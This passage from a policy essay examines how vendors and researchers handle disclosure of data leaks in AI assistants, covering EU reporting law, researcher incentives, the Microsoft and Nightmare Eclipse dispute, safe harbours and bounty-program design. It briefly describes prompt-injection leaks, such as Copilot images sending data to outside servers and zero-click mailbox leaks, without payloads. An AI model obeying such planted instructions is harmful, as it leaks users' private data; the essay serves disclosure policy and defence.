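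After the fix, the announcement should name what the vendor repaired. Other researchers can test a specific claim such as "Microsoft has stopped Copilot's images from reaching outside servers through Bing." Announcing that "Microsoft has fixed the prompt injection" suggests that the assistant no longer follows strangers' instructions, which no vendor can promise.

### What EU law has required since September 2026

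The EU adopted the Cyber Resilience Act in 2024, and its first duties for manufacturers took effect on 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns of active exploitation of a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go through a single platform to a national incident-response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users. These duties cover products that were already on the market when they took effect.

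The Act counts a flaw as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it on someone's system without permission. A researcher leaking a planted string from a test account doesn't count. None of the four leaks in the table had a known victim, so the rule would not have required their vendors to report them, however serious they were.

Whether the Act covers a cloud assistant depends on how people use the assistant. The Act regulates "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software sold in the EU, along with remote processing that the manufacturer is responsible for designing and that the product needs for at least one of its functions. The servers behind an installed app such as Claude Desktop, Cursor or ChatGPT's phone app seem to fit that description. The Act generally doesn't cover a service that people use only through a website.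 Another EU law, the NIS2 directive, requires cloud providers to report significant incidents, but a flaw that nobody has exploited isn't an incident.

Microsoft 365 Copilot is harder to classify because it runs both in a browser and in installed programs such as Word and Outlook. A leak that affects the installed versions probably comes under the Act, even if the faulty code is on Microsoft's servers. A finder with evidence of real attacks should therefore say in the report which apps the leak affects. The finder should also tell the vendor about the evidence at once, because the 24 hours start when the vendor becomes aware of the exploitation.

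Most of the Act's other requirements, including the duty to have a disclosure policy, apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will also have to publish information about each flaw they fix once a security update is available, including a description, the affected product, the severity and what users should do. For software that customers install and update themselves, a manufacturer that paid a bounty and fixed the flaw but published nothing would then break the law, unless it had a good reason to delay publication until users could update.

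## How vendors' responses change researchers' willingness to report

The Cyber Resilience Act sets out what manufacturers must report, but it doesn't require independent researchers to report the flaws they find. Vendors depend on researchers choosing to do so, often after many hours of work and with no promise of payment. How a vendor handles one report can affect whether the researcher sends another, but there is less evidence of how often this happens than researchers' complaints suggest.

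### Report, publish, sell or keep quiet

A researcher who can prove a leak and reports it privately can earn a bounty and public credit, but has to wait and may get neither. Publishing at once guarantees attention and puts pressure on the vendor, but it usually forfeits the bounty and exposes users until the vendor fixes the flaw.

A finder can also sell the flaw. Some buyers, such as the Zero Day Initiative, run by the security company Trend Micro, pass flaws on to the vendor. Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*, an early statement of its policy, counts a sale to such a service as coordinated disclosure. Other buyers want to use the flaw or resell it to someone who will, so they don't tell the vendor. A leak in a hosted assistant is probably worth less to those buyers than a flaw in Windows, because the vendor can fix it for every customer at once.

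A researcher who keeps quiet spends no more time on the leak and faces almost no legal risk, but the leak stays open for the next person who finds it. Vendors know least about this choice because they have no record of reports that researchers decide not to send.

Whether researchers report a flaw depends mainly on the chance of acceptance, the payment, the credit, the time involved and the legal risk. Reports of AI leaks are harder to get accepted because a vendor may argue that a model obeying hidden text isn't a vulnerability. They also take more time, since the finder may need dozens of trials to establish a success rate, while many ordinary flaws can be proved in one run.

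Microsoft now ties credit more closely to payment. Microsoft (2026) announced that from July it would rank its Most Valuable Researchers by the bounty money they had earned. It had previously also awarded points, which recognised useful reports on products that paid no bounty. Everyone who sends a valid report is now named on a separate list of honourable mentions.

### An illustrative calculation

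Suppose Dana, an independent researcher, has found a zero-click leak in the consumer version of Copilot. Her award is the midpoint of Microsoft's $2,000 to $8,000 range for a Critical prompt injection, and the other numbers below are invented. The time she spent finding the leak doesn't count, because she can't get it back whatever she does next.

- If Microsoft accepts the report, she gets $5,000 and credit worth $2,000 to her in future work.
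- The chance of acceptance is 60%.
- Reporting takes 30 hours of testing and correspondence, which she values at $60 an hour.
- There is a 1% chance of a legal dispute that would cost her $50,000.

The expected value of reporting is the average result if she could make the same choice many times:

0.6 × ($5,000 + $2,000) − (30 × $60) − (0.01 × $50,000) = $1,900

If she publishes at once, she gets the $2,000 of credit for certain and spends only ten hours, but she gives up the award. If her legal risk rises to 4%, publishing is worth −$600, which is the $2,000 of credit minus $600 for her time and $2,000 in expected legal costs. Staying silent is worth $0, and reporting is worth more than either, so she reports.

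The table shows how two changes would affect her choice. In the middle column, an earlier report went badly, so she now expects a 30% chance of acceptance and 45 hours of work. In the last column, the vendor has threatened people who publish, so she now puts the legal risk of publishing at 8%. The threat also makes her nervous about the vendor in general, so she puts the legal risk of reporting at 4%.

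| Choice | Starting assumptions | After a bad experience | After a legal threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report privately | $1,900 | −$1,100 | $400 |
| Publish at once | −$600 | −$600 | −$2,600 |
| Keep quiet | $0 | $0 | $0 |

After a bad experience, silence is her best choice financially. She would publish only if warning users or putting pressure on the vendor were worth more than $600 to her. A legal threat makes publishing much less attractive, as the vendor intends, but it also makes reporting less attractive. If she has had a bad experience and faces a threat, reporting and publishing each cost her $2,600, so she keeps quiet.

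Under the starting assumptions, reporting stops being worthwhile when the chance of acceptance falls below about 33%. A sale would have to bring the researcher more than $1,900 after accounting for her time and legal risk. The calculation leaves out the wish to protect users, which leads many people to report flaws without pay.

### Microsoft and Nightmare Eclipse

The most public disclosure dispute of 2026 concerned flaws in Windows, but it is relevant to Copilot because the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC) receives reports about both.

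In early April a researcher calling himself Nightmare Eclipse posted working attack code on GitHub for an unpatched flaw in Microsoft Defender, the antivirus program built into Windows. He called it BlueHammer. Two more Defender exploits, RedSun and UnDefend, followed that month. Contropiano's *Il fragile patto di fiducia della cybersecurity* (2026) reports that between 10 and 16 April the security company Huntress saw an intruder try all three against one business, apparently without success. Microsoft has acknowledged in its advisories that attackers have used all three, according to The Record's *Microsoft calls zero-day releases ‘never justifiable’ as researcher threatens to drop more*.

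He had released three more exploits by 17 May, according to Clubic's *Microsoft tente-t-il de faire taire un chercheur* (2026). One of them, YellowKey, bypassed BitLocker, Windows' disk encryption, with a modified USB stick and a restart. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed his account, and so did GitLab, a similar site he had moved to.

Microsoft responded on 27 May in *A shared responsibility* (2026), writing that publishing attack code for unpatched flaws was "never justifiable". It said its Digital Crimes Unit, which brings civil cases and refers others to the police, would continue "bringing cases against these actors and those that enable their criminal activity". The post didn't name Nightmare Eclipse. "These actors" meant the attackers described in the post's previous sentence, but people who publish attack code could easily count as those who "enable" them.

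Many researchers read it as a threat. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty program, predicted that it would "only result in security researchers distrusting Microsoft", according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Faces Backlash Over Criminal Probe Threat Against Security Researcher*. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft employee, called it "a new low" but said he didn't support the releases either. In *MSRC; Tell The Whole Story Please*, Jericho (2026) objected to the idea that researchers share responsibility for Microsoft's customers. He argued that they owe a vendor no unpaid work and that Microsoft was wrong to imply that it pays everyone who reports privately.

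Jericho is right on both points, but neither addresses Microsoft's main complaint. Huntress saw an intruder using BlueHammer about a week after its release, before Microsoft had a fix. A researcher may have no duty to help a vendor and still be wrong to give attackers a way into its customers' computers.

On 1 June Microsoft said it had "no intention to pursue action against individuals conducting or publishing their security research", but would still work with the police when someone broke the law and caused real harm to customers. The company also admitted that "some interactions have fallen short", according to The Record's *Microsoft says it will not pursue security researchers after zero-day backlash*. It published this statement on social media and still had the May post online in August, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft threatened legal action*.

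Nightmare Eclipse kept releasing exploits after the softer statement. In August, hours after Microsoft's monthly updates, he published ShieldBreak, which he described as a way around Microsoft's July fix for a flaw he had disclosed earlier. TechRadar's *Microsoft's nemesis returns* reports that Beaumont got it to work on a fully updated copy of Windows 11. In September, according to Arghire's *Nightmare Eclipse Drops CrowdStrike, Nvidia, Avast Zero-Day Exploits* (2026), he released exploits for products from other companies, including CrowdStrike, Nvidia and Avast.

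His November release, SignDrop, could give an ordinary user full control of a Windows computer. It worked on only one of researcher Will Dormann's many machines, according to Slashdot's *Windows 0-Day Dropped By Disgruntled Researcher Hands Hackers System Rights* (2026). Microsoft said it had no evidence that attackers were using it.

### Two accounts of the dispute

In the spring, Nightmare Eclipse said that Microsoft had deleted the account he used to report flaws, withheld bounties and removed his name from an advisory. Microsoft said that nobody had given it the details of the six flaws before he published them. A spokesperson added that the company doesn't remove researchers' reporting accounts and couldn't tell which account he meant. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Tries to Calm Legal Threat Fears After Zero-Day Disclosure Backlash* nevertheless reported as fact that Microsoft had disabled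 the account. No outsider has verified either side's version.

In September he gave a different explanation. He identified himself as Abdelhamid Naceri, who had worked at MSRC in Germany until Microsoft dismissed him. Burnel (2026) retells his account in *Windows Zero-Days*. In September 2024 a manager wrote that the security team was concerned he had put customers at risk by "sharing information about a vulnerability with external parties". Naceri says Microsoft never told him which vulnerability or which parties it meant. He challenged the dismissal in a Cologne labour court, but the court upheld it. He described the releases as a protest against how Microsoft had treated him and said "it was never about the bounties". Microsoft had not publicly responded to his account when Burnel wrote.

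Xakep's *Nightmare Eclipse раскрыл свою личность и опубликовал новый 0-day-эксплоит* (2026) reports that Nightmare Eclipse admitted lying when he said Microsoft had sued him. The claim had spread widely while researchers were worried about legal threats.

Commentators had treated the dispute as a lesson about reporting. *Accusation, Trust, and the Future of Vulnerability Disclosure* (Simpson, 2026), written in July, presents it as the result of a vendor closing its reporting channel to a researcher. Since September, it has seemed to be mainly an employment dispute. Faster triage or a bigger bounty might not have prevented it, and a grievance against Microsoft doesn't explain the researcher's attacks on Avast or Nvidia. The releases are therefore weak evidence that poor handling of reports drives finders to publish.

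The reaction to Microsoft's May post is better evidence because the people who objected were judging the threat itself, not his employment history. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for researchers, reports that dozens of Windows researchers described their own bad experiences with MSRC within a day. In 2024 the Zero Day Initiative had already complained that Microsoft had patched a flaw it reported without acknowledging it. Haifei Li, a researcher at Check Point, said Microsoft had fixed one of his without telling him.

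These accounts show that researchers were unhappy, but not that they stopped reporting. In *Microsoft reaches for olive branch after public dustup with 0-day researcher*, Page (2026) reports that Nightmare Eclipse claimed other researchers had begun giving him flaws after Microsoft's response. If true, that would be direct evidence of lost reports, but it depends on his word, and he later admitted inventing a lawsuit.

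### Ammar Askar's one hour of notice

Ammar Askar's case fits the pattern more closely. On 2 June 2026, the day after Microsoft's conciliatory statement, he published a working exploit for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, and explained his reasons. He had warned a contact on GitHub's security team about an hour earlier.

The flaw was in the version of VS Code that runs in a web browser. Askar's *1-Click GitHub Token Stealing via a VSCode Bug* showed that clicking one link could be enough to steal a user's GitHub token. SecurityWeek's *VS Code Vulnerability Allows One-Click GitHub Token Theft* explains that the link opened a malicious notebook, a document that can contain code. The notebook simulated keystrokes to install an extension, which sent the token to the attacker. With the token, the attacker could read and change every project the victim could, including private ones.

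Askar said that MSRC had "silently" fixed an earlier VS Code flaw he had reported, given him no credit, and denied that the flaw affected security. He said he would publish future VS Code flaws in the same way, according to The Record's *Researcher publishes GitHub token-stealing exploit, blames Microsoft’s disclosure process*. devtake, a news site for developers, quotes him calling public disclosure "one of the few levers I have" to influence Microsoft.

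In Dana's terms, Askar had learned from the earlier report to expect no credit for reporting, and he valued the chance to put pressure on the vendor. The vendor's response to one report directly affected his next decision. But only his account of the earlier report is public, and Microsoft didn't answer The Record's question about whether it had credited him.

Microsoft fixed the browser version on 3 June, one day after he published. It had taken nearly five months to fix EchoLeak, which was reported privately. One fix may have been much harder than the other, so the comparison doesn't prove that publishing works faster, but other researchers will notice the difference. Anyone who opened a malicious notebook link during that day could have had their token stolen. The desktop version, which was harder to attack, still appeared to be unpatched.

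### What researchers tell surveys

The most detailed academic study of what finders want is *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem* by Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, published at USENIX Security in 2023. They asked 56 bug hunters what matters to them about bounty programs, which produced 54 factors. Another 159 people rated the importance of each factor, and the researchers then interviewed 24.

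Rewards and the chance to learn were the most important benefits for hunters, and a program's scope was the main reason they preferred one over another. The most serious difficulty was poor communication, such as vendors not replying or disputing a finding. Reputation was among the least important motives, which seems at odds with Askar's anger about credit. But hunters who don't work for fame may still resent a vendor that uses their work without acknowledging it.

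In a survey of 414 researchers that the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published in 2016, 60% cited the threat of legal action as a reason they might not work with a vendor. Simpson notes that 92% said they generally used some form of coordinated disclosure, and 70% expected regular updates. Only 15% expected a bounty. Those who had instead published their findings often said that communication with the vendor had broken down first.

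The 60% and the 92% come from the same survey, so most of the people who worried about legal action must still have been reporting flaws through coordinated disclosure. The fear may delay a report, lead the finder to use an intermediary, or stop only the riskiest reports.

Both surveys relied on volunteers. People with strong complaints may be more likely to answer, while those who have given up reporting may be harder to reach. The samples are also small compared with the number of people who look for flaws, and both surveys predate the market for AI leaks. Surveys like these can show what researchers dislike and roughly how they rank their complaints, but not how many reports vendors have lost, because measuring that would require asking people about flaws they had decided to keep secret.

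Microsoft's annual totals show what people did, but they cover only those who reported. The average payments in the last column are calculated from the other figures.

| Year to 30 June | Total paid | Researchers paid | Eligible reports | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $17 million | 344 | 1,469 | About $11,600 |
| 2026 | Over $20 million | 562 | 2,531 | About $7,900 |

Between 2025 and 2026, the number of eligible reports to Microsoft's bug bounty program rose by 72% and the number of paid researchers by 63%. The 2025 totals come from Microsoft (2025), except for the number of reports, which comes from Digitpatrox's *Microsoft pays record 17 million in bounties over the last 12 months*. The 2026 totals come from eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Bug Bounty Payouts Reach $20 Million as Researcher Participation Surges*. A vendor could reasonably cite such growth as a sign that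 researchers had not lost trust in it.

But Microsoft had also started accepting flaws in more products, which ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program* gives as part of the reason for the rise in payments. AI tools also helped researchers produce more reports. Only five weeks of the year came after the May post, too few to show any effect of the threat. The total could also rise even if the vendor lost some of its best reports, for example if 50 experienced researchers left while 300 newcomers joined. The number of one year's reporters who came back the next would be more informative, but the published totals don't include it.

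### Finders who keep reporting privately

Gruss, co-founder of the team that found EchoLeak, had said publicly that Microsoft took too long to fix it. The team still reported ReLeak privately in July and August 2026, two months after the dispute over the Digital Crimes Unit, and published only after Microsoft had closed all three routes. Varonis and Rubrik also reported the Copilot flaws they found and published after the fixes.

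All three companies sell security products, and their incentives differ from Dana's. Their staff get a salary whether or not Microsoft accepts a report. The account they publish after the fix serves as advertising, which is worth far more to them than a bounty of a few thousand dollars. They also have lawyers. In the worked example, if public attention were worth $40,000 to a company and it could publish after the fix whether or not Microsoft paid, reporting would be profitable even after a bad experience.

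Companies also have more to lose by publishing early. Many of Cato's customers presumably use Microsoft 365, so releasing an unfixed Copilot attack would endanger them. A company that wants to keep working with Microsoft has another reason to wait, but even companies may not wait indefinitely, as Mindgard showed by publishing the Cursor flaw before it was fixed.

Independent researchers gain less from waiting than companies do. Bounties may be a significant part of their income, credit may help them find work, and they pay any legal costs themselves. A vendor that treats researchers badly is therefore likely to lose independent ones before it loses companies. Its reporting program may still seem to work well because companies keep sending reports, often with good evidence.

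Losing independent researchers matters if they look in different places than companies do. Companies have a commercial reason to prefer famous products and attacks that make headlines, such as zero-click leaks in Copilot. A flaw in a smaller assistant may interest only someone who happens to use it. No published study compares what the two groups find, so this difference is only a plausible guess.

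### Legal protection in the United States

In the US, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act gives vendors and prosecutors some power over finders, because it makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation. In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Act for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way meant to avoid harm, and who use what they learn primarily to improve the security or safety of such systems or their users. It doesn't cover people who look for flaws in order to extort the owner.

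A finder who leaks a planted string between two test accounts and reports it to the vendor seems to fit that description well. A finder who continues into a stranger's mailbox after an accidental leak has a much weaker case. Attacks on the vendor's own machines are less clear. Rubrik's ChatMate, for example, broke out of a code sandbox, which is closer to what the Act traditionally covers than making Copilot display an image.

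The policy directs only federal prosecutors, not state or foreign ones. The Act also lets companies sue, and the department can change the policy without Congress.

*Policy Pulse* says that no prosecutor has charged a researcher under the Act solely for publishing a proof of concept. The threat in Microsoft's May post was therefore probably more alarming than its legal basis justified. But an independent researcher may have to pay a lawyer to find that out, and some will keep quiet instead. According to The Record, Moussouris wrote that threats from vendors push researchers towards not disclosing flaws at all, which is "far worse" than releasing a zero-day.

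A vendor can also withdraw legal protection for researchers after a finding embarrasses it. Simpson describes how Voatz, which makes a mobile voting app, clashed in 2020 with MIT researchers who had found flaws in the app. The company denied the findings, removed its legal protections for independent researchers and, according to some of those involved, reported one researcher to the FBI. HackerOne then dropped Voatz from its platform.

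### The planned UK defence

The UK's Computer Misuse Act of 1990 has no specific defence for security testing. In May 2026 the government announced that it would add one through a National Security Bill. According to *Policy Pulse*, the proposed defence would cover only British nationals with chartered accreditation from the UK Cyber Security Council, about 300 people, or 0.4% of a workforce of 69,600.

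Even those 300 would have a defence only when scanning for known vulnerabilities. The defence would not cover confirming that a flaw is real, which is the central step in proving a leak. It also would not cover bug bounty work, academic or independent research, or anything done by AI agents. As proposed in May, it would not protect someone in Britain who repeated the ReLeak team's work, in which AI agents wrote and tested the prompts.

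Such a defence, if broad, could help criminals who claim after their arrest that they were only testing. Accreditation lets a court quickly check who someone is, but it is little evidence that a particular test was careful. Under the Justice Department's policy, prosecutors instead consider the person's purpose and conduct. This approach covers far more honest finders but requires a harder judgement from prosecutors.

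### Safe harbour for testing AI

Because the law protects few finders with certainty, the vendor's own promise matters a great deal. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that AI companies should promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for testing the companies' systems in good faith. Protection from suspension matters because testing an assistant often means sending it text that its terms of use forbid. A finder who loses an account also loses the test mailbox, the conversation records and the means of checking a fix.

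Ordinary safe-harbour terms may also not cover AI leaks. If the terms cover "security vulnerabilities" and the vendor classifies a leak as a model safety issue, the finder may not know whether the testing was authorised. Anthropic at first classified Rehberger's report as a model safety issue, but soon reversed the decision. In January 2026, HackerOne tried to fix this problem with a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research. Companies on its platform that adopt it agree to treat such research as authorised and to relax terms of use that would otherwise forbid it.

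A vendor can make this promise only for its own systems. ShadowLeak involved OpenAI's servers and a Gmail account, and permission from OpenAI would not have bound Google. A researcher whose test involves two companies' products should therefore check both companies' rules.

Microsoft's June statement that it had "no intention" of pursuing researchers is weaker than a safe harbour, because it doesn't specify which tests are authorised and Microsoft could change its mind. A researcher planning to test Copilot is better off relying on Microsoft's written rules for the product.

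## Running a reporting program that keeps useful reports coming

Reporting a leak is voluntary, and the vendor writes most of the rules that make it worthwhile. Some, such as a promise not to sue, cost the vendor almost nothing. Others have become expensive because one person with an AI tool can now send dozens of reports a week.

### Scope, channel and response time

A vendor can define its program's scope by listing kinds of flaw, describing harms or giving examples. Many vendors that accept reports of AI flaws use lists. Piao and colleagues quote one from Glean, which sells an AI assistant for searching company documents: "LLM related attacks: Data exfiltration; Insecure output handling." A triager can check a report against a list quickly, but a researcher has to guess what each heading covers. Examples are clearer, although researchers may take them for the only cases that count. Hugging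 Face, which hosts AI models, therefore adds that its categories "are not exhaustive". The travel site Priceline decides case by case, which leaves room for new attacks but makes its decisions hard to predict. For data leaks, a vendor probably does best to describe the harm and add a few examples.

Reports can arrive by email, through the vendor's own form or through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. Email is easiest for the researcher. But Daniel Stenberg, who founded the free data-transfer program curl, which runs on billions of devices, refuses vulnerability reports by email because his team can't keep track of them or easily publish the full exchange afterwards (Stenberg, 2026, *What the bliss taught us*). HackerOne and Bugcrowd have added categories for AI flaws to their forms, so a researcher can report one even if the vendor's policy doesn't mention AI. Vendors should use the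 same channel for security flaws and model problems and let their own staff sort them, because a data leak can look like either, as Rehberger's report to Anthropic did.

Of the policies that mention AI, 65% commit the vendor to a response time, compared with 31% of the others. These commitments range from "within 90 days" to "as soon as possible", and neither helps a researcher much. A vendor could instead promise a reply from a person within three business days, a decision within two weeks, and regular updates after that. Short deadlines are risky because a vendor that misses one gives the finder a reason to publish. The vendor can reduce that risk by promising a quick decision only on reports that demonstrate a leak between two test accounts.

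### Price and credit

Piao and colleagues found 33 bounty programs that published what they pay for AI flaws. Twenty paid the same rates for AI flaws as for ordinary ones. Nine paid more than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. No program's top award for an AI flaw exceeded its top award for an ordinary one.

Paying the same for AI flaws as for other flaws avoids arguments about whether a leak through an image counts as an AI flaw. Paying more for AI flaws attracts researchers to a new product and compensates them for the dozens of trials that a leak can require. Some vendors may want to pay less because rewording a known injection may take only minutes, and they don't want to pay for every version. Paying once for each fault that engineers have to repair solves this problem better than lowering awards. A researcher who finds a new exit channel gets the full award,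 and one who submits another wording for a known channel gets nothing. This works only if the vendor doesn't treat all prompt injection as a single fault, because it would then never have to pay for another injection report.

Vendors often don't credit the people who report vulnerabilities, even though crediting them costs much less than paying them. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, examined 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026. The credits field of the official record named a finder for only 43% of them. Including vendors' advisories and other sources raised the share to 73%. Vendors can ask all finders, including unpaid ones, whether and how they want to be named, and put any credit in both the advisory and the CVE record.

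### Safe harbour, appeal and public notice

Piao and colleagues found a safe harbour in 67% of policies that mention AI and 18% of the others. Together, that is about 54 policies, so about one in five of the 264 vendors offered a safe harbour. Vendors that mention AI also tend to have fuller policies, so mentioning AI probably isn't what leads them to offer protection.

Company lawyers may worry that a broad promise would protect someone who reads strangers' mail. The vendor can limit the promise to people who test on their own accounts with planted data and stop after the first leak. The vendor should also promise not to suspend these testers' accounts. For Dana, the independent researcher in the earlier example, a safe harbour that cut her legal risk from 4% to 1% would be worth $1,500. Because she has a 60% chance of acceptance, the vendor would have to raise the award by $2,500 to have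 the same effect.

An appeal gives the vendor a second chance to notice a good report. Zheng and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical HackerOne reports that had received different decisions, and found that reporters with higher reputations tended to do better. The second reviewer should therefore be someone new who can't see the reporter's name or record. If a program rejects 190 reports a month and a tenth of the reporters appeal, reviewing each appeal for 45 minutes takes about 14 hours a month. Allowing only one appeal per report limits this workload. Anyone can object to curl's decisions in public, and the project reassesses a report if the argument is convincing.

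After a fix, the vendor can say nothing, post a short notice or publish the whole report. Silence avoids embarrassment and questions from customers, but it hides the finder's work and prevents customers from checking their own records. Publishing whole reports teaches other researchers what the vendor accepts, as Google intends with its larger awards, but staff must spend time removing personal details and working attack text. Rejected reports would be as useful to researchers, but the injections they describe may still work, so a vendor should publish only a summary of its reasons for rejecting them.

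### What curl and Google have seen

curl has described the effect of AI-generated reports in more detail than most organisations. For years, more than 15% of the reports it received described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the number of reports doubled and the share of real ones fell below 5%, according to Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports* (2026). Each report also took longer to check. When Stenberg asked follow-up questions, some people pasted them into a chatbot and sent him its answer.

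curl ended its bounty in January 2026, after it had paid out more than $100,000 for about 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, by The Stack's account. Fewer reports arrived in the first weeks. In a February email, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, thought it too early to draw conclusions and said that AI slop (careless AI-generated reports) had already reached the new inbox. In March curl went back to using HackerOne. The number of reports doubled again, but this time about 15–16% were real, according to daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a summary of one of Stenberg's posts. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a passage from Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes in *The pressure*.

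Stenberg now says that invented reports have almost disappeared since the spring, although every recent report involved AI. His problem has become the number of good reports. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reports that the team confirmed five of them (11%). Another 36 were real bugs with no security effect, three were not bugs, and one had the problem backwards. In September, an Anthropic researcher using the same service had reported one of the worst curl flaws in years, which a ban on AI-generated reports would have excluded.

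Google stopped accepting reports of product flaws in its bounty program for open-source software on 1 October 2026 because the "vast majority" of automated reports were invalid. It promised an update in the first quarter of 2027, according to Markovic (2026) in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Keverenge (2026), in *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*, notes that Google had warned in March about invented bugs and reports of little consequence. Tom's Hardware's *Google freezes open-source bug bounty program amid flood of invalid AI slop* adds that Intel suspended a bounty worth up to $100,000 per flaw but has not confirmed that AI was the reason.

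Google was still paying for reports when it closed the program, whereas curl had stopped paying, which fits the idea that money attracts careless reports. But Google and curl may also define "invalid" differently. If Google's definition includes harmless bugs, four-fifths of Anthropic's batch to curl would have been invalid by that standard.

### What triage costs

Suppose a vendor receives 200 reports a month and spends 45 minutes on each. That takes 150 hours, roughly one employee's full-time work. The table also includes ten hours to repair and publish each real flaw, a figure that is also hypothetical.

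| Share of reports that are valid | Valid reports | Triage hours per valid report | Repair hours | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 15 | 100 | 250 |
| 10% | 20 | 7.5 | 200 | 350 |
| 20% | 40 | 3.75 | 400 | 550 |

As the reports improve, the vendor spends less time finding each real flaw but more time overall. A filter helps a vendor in the first row, but a vendor in the last row needs more engineers. curl was close to the first row in 2025 and is now closer to the last.

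Triaging an AI leak report is likely to take longer than 45 minutes. A triager may need seven tries to reproduce an attack that works 35% of the time. At five minutes each, those tries take 35 minutes, not counting any reading or analysis.

A vendor could have a language model screen reports before staff read them. Zheng and colleagues tested this on published HackerOne reports, and GPT-5 accepted about 72% of the invalid ones and rejected about 9% of the valid ones. At those rates, a program that receives 200 reports a month, 5% of them valid, would save staff from reading about 53 reports, or 40 hours of work, but lose about one of the ten real flaws. A smaller model that the researchers trained on past decisions did better. At its error rates, the same program would save about 61 hours a month and lose a real flaw roughly every two months. Newer models may do better, but most of the published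 reports were valid, so the results may not carry over to programs that receive mostly invalid ones. A vendor could use a model to decide which reports staff read first, without letting it reject any.

### Ways to cut the load, and whom they drive away

curl first tried asking people whether they had used AI. According to LWN, a news site that covers Linux, this worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Banning them didn't work well either, since anyone could open a new account the next day. A ban on AI would now exclude good finders as well, such as the team behind ReLeak.

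Requiring a deposit, refunded if the report is valid, makes careless reports cost money. If 5% of reports are valid, curl's average award of about $1,150 gives senders an average of about $57 per report. A $50 deposit would cut that to about $10, so many people would stop. With an average award of $5,000, the same deposit would still leave about $200 per report and deter hardly anyone except those whose reports are almost never valid. It would also put off people who want to help without being paid and those who can't easily send money abroad.

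Reputation limits restrict what newcomers can send. They stop one person from submitting 50 reports in a day, but they also block people who find something important on their first attempt. Mosk's data suggest that newcomers matter. Among 13 large US companies that gained access to a powerful AI model in 2026, the number of flaws found only by people who had no credit in 2024 roughly quadrupled. A mild limit allows each new account one open report at a time, so a newcomer can still report a serious leak at once.

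Requiring proof works well for AI leaks because an honest finder can easily plant a string in a test account and show that it reached a server, and the vendor can easily recognise it. AI tools can also fake a convincing log, so staff should repeat the test or run it automatically in their own test account. Rejecting every report without proof would turn away people who find a leak by accident, as Uzonyi did in ChatGPT. A vendor can require proof for payment or a quick decision and still read reports without it.

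Lower pay mainly drives away independent researchers. If Microsoft halved Dana's $5,000 award, the expected value of reporting would fall from $1,900 to $400. With no award it would be −$1,100, and she wouldn't report. Security companies such as Varonis and Cato would probably keep reporting for the publicity. curl's experience doesn't show that ending payment reduces the load for long, since the number of reports soon passed its earlier level. Cutting only the smallest awards would discourage minor reports and keep the incentive to look for serious leaks.

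Closing the channel saves the most work, at least for a while. curl accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, and Stenberg ignored the one sent to his private address. The maintainers recovered, caught up on other work and saw no emergency. But Stenberg didn't know whether attackers had gained anything, and he expected a backlog with many duplicates. A researcher who finds a zero-click leak while the channel is closed may publish or sell it. Google's partial closure is less risky because the company still accepts reports of attacks on its software supply chain and of flaws in some cloud products.

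Since 26 October, curl has handled reports of low and medium severity in public so that outsiders can help assess and fix them, and has kept only serious ones private. This approach suits a volunteer project, but a zero-click leak of private mail is rarely minor, and an attacker could use a public report immediately. An AI assistant's vendor could more safely handle reports of harmless bugs this way.

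For most assistants, the best choice seems to be limiting open reports and requiring proof for the fast queue. Both measures target bulk submissions but still let someone with a single real finding report it.

### When the vendor searches its own code with AI

In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected US companies early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model much better than earlier ones at finding software flaws. Independent researchers didn't get access. Mosk studied what these researchers did once the companies could search their own code with the model.

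He followed 7,237 outside researchers credited with finding at least one flaw published in 2024. For each, he calculated the shares of those flaws that were in code from the 13 participating companies, other non-Chinese companies and Chinese companies. He then tracked the researchers' credits every month from January 2025 to September 2026. His comparison group was researchers who had worked only on Chinese companies' code, because Anthropic bars those companies from its models.

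After the launch, researchers who had worked only on the participating companies' code reported 57% fewer flaws there than the comparison group. They reported about two and a half times as many in other non-Chinese companies' code, and they were no less likely to be active in a given month. Mosk concludes that they moved to code where they didn't have to compete with the model.

The effect on each person was small, about one fewer flaw every two years in the participating companies' code for each of the 981 researchers who had done most of their 2024 work on it. Some of the drop may have begun before the launch, since their advantage on that code was already shrinking during 2025. The comparison group is also small, with only 185 researchers who had found most of their flaws in Chinese products. A few large vendors account for most of the differences between researchers, so the 7,237 people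 provide much less independent evidence than a sample of that size normally would.

Outside reports to the participating companies roughly tripled after the companies got the model, mostly because of newcomers. The flaws their own teams found rose from about 4 to 32 per company per month. A vendor that acquires a better AI tool may therefore lose some of its regular researchers and still receive more reports than before.

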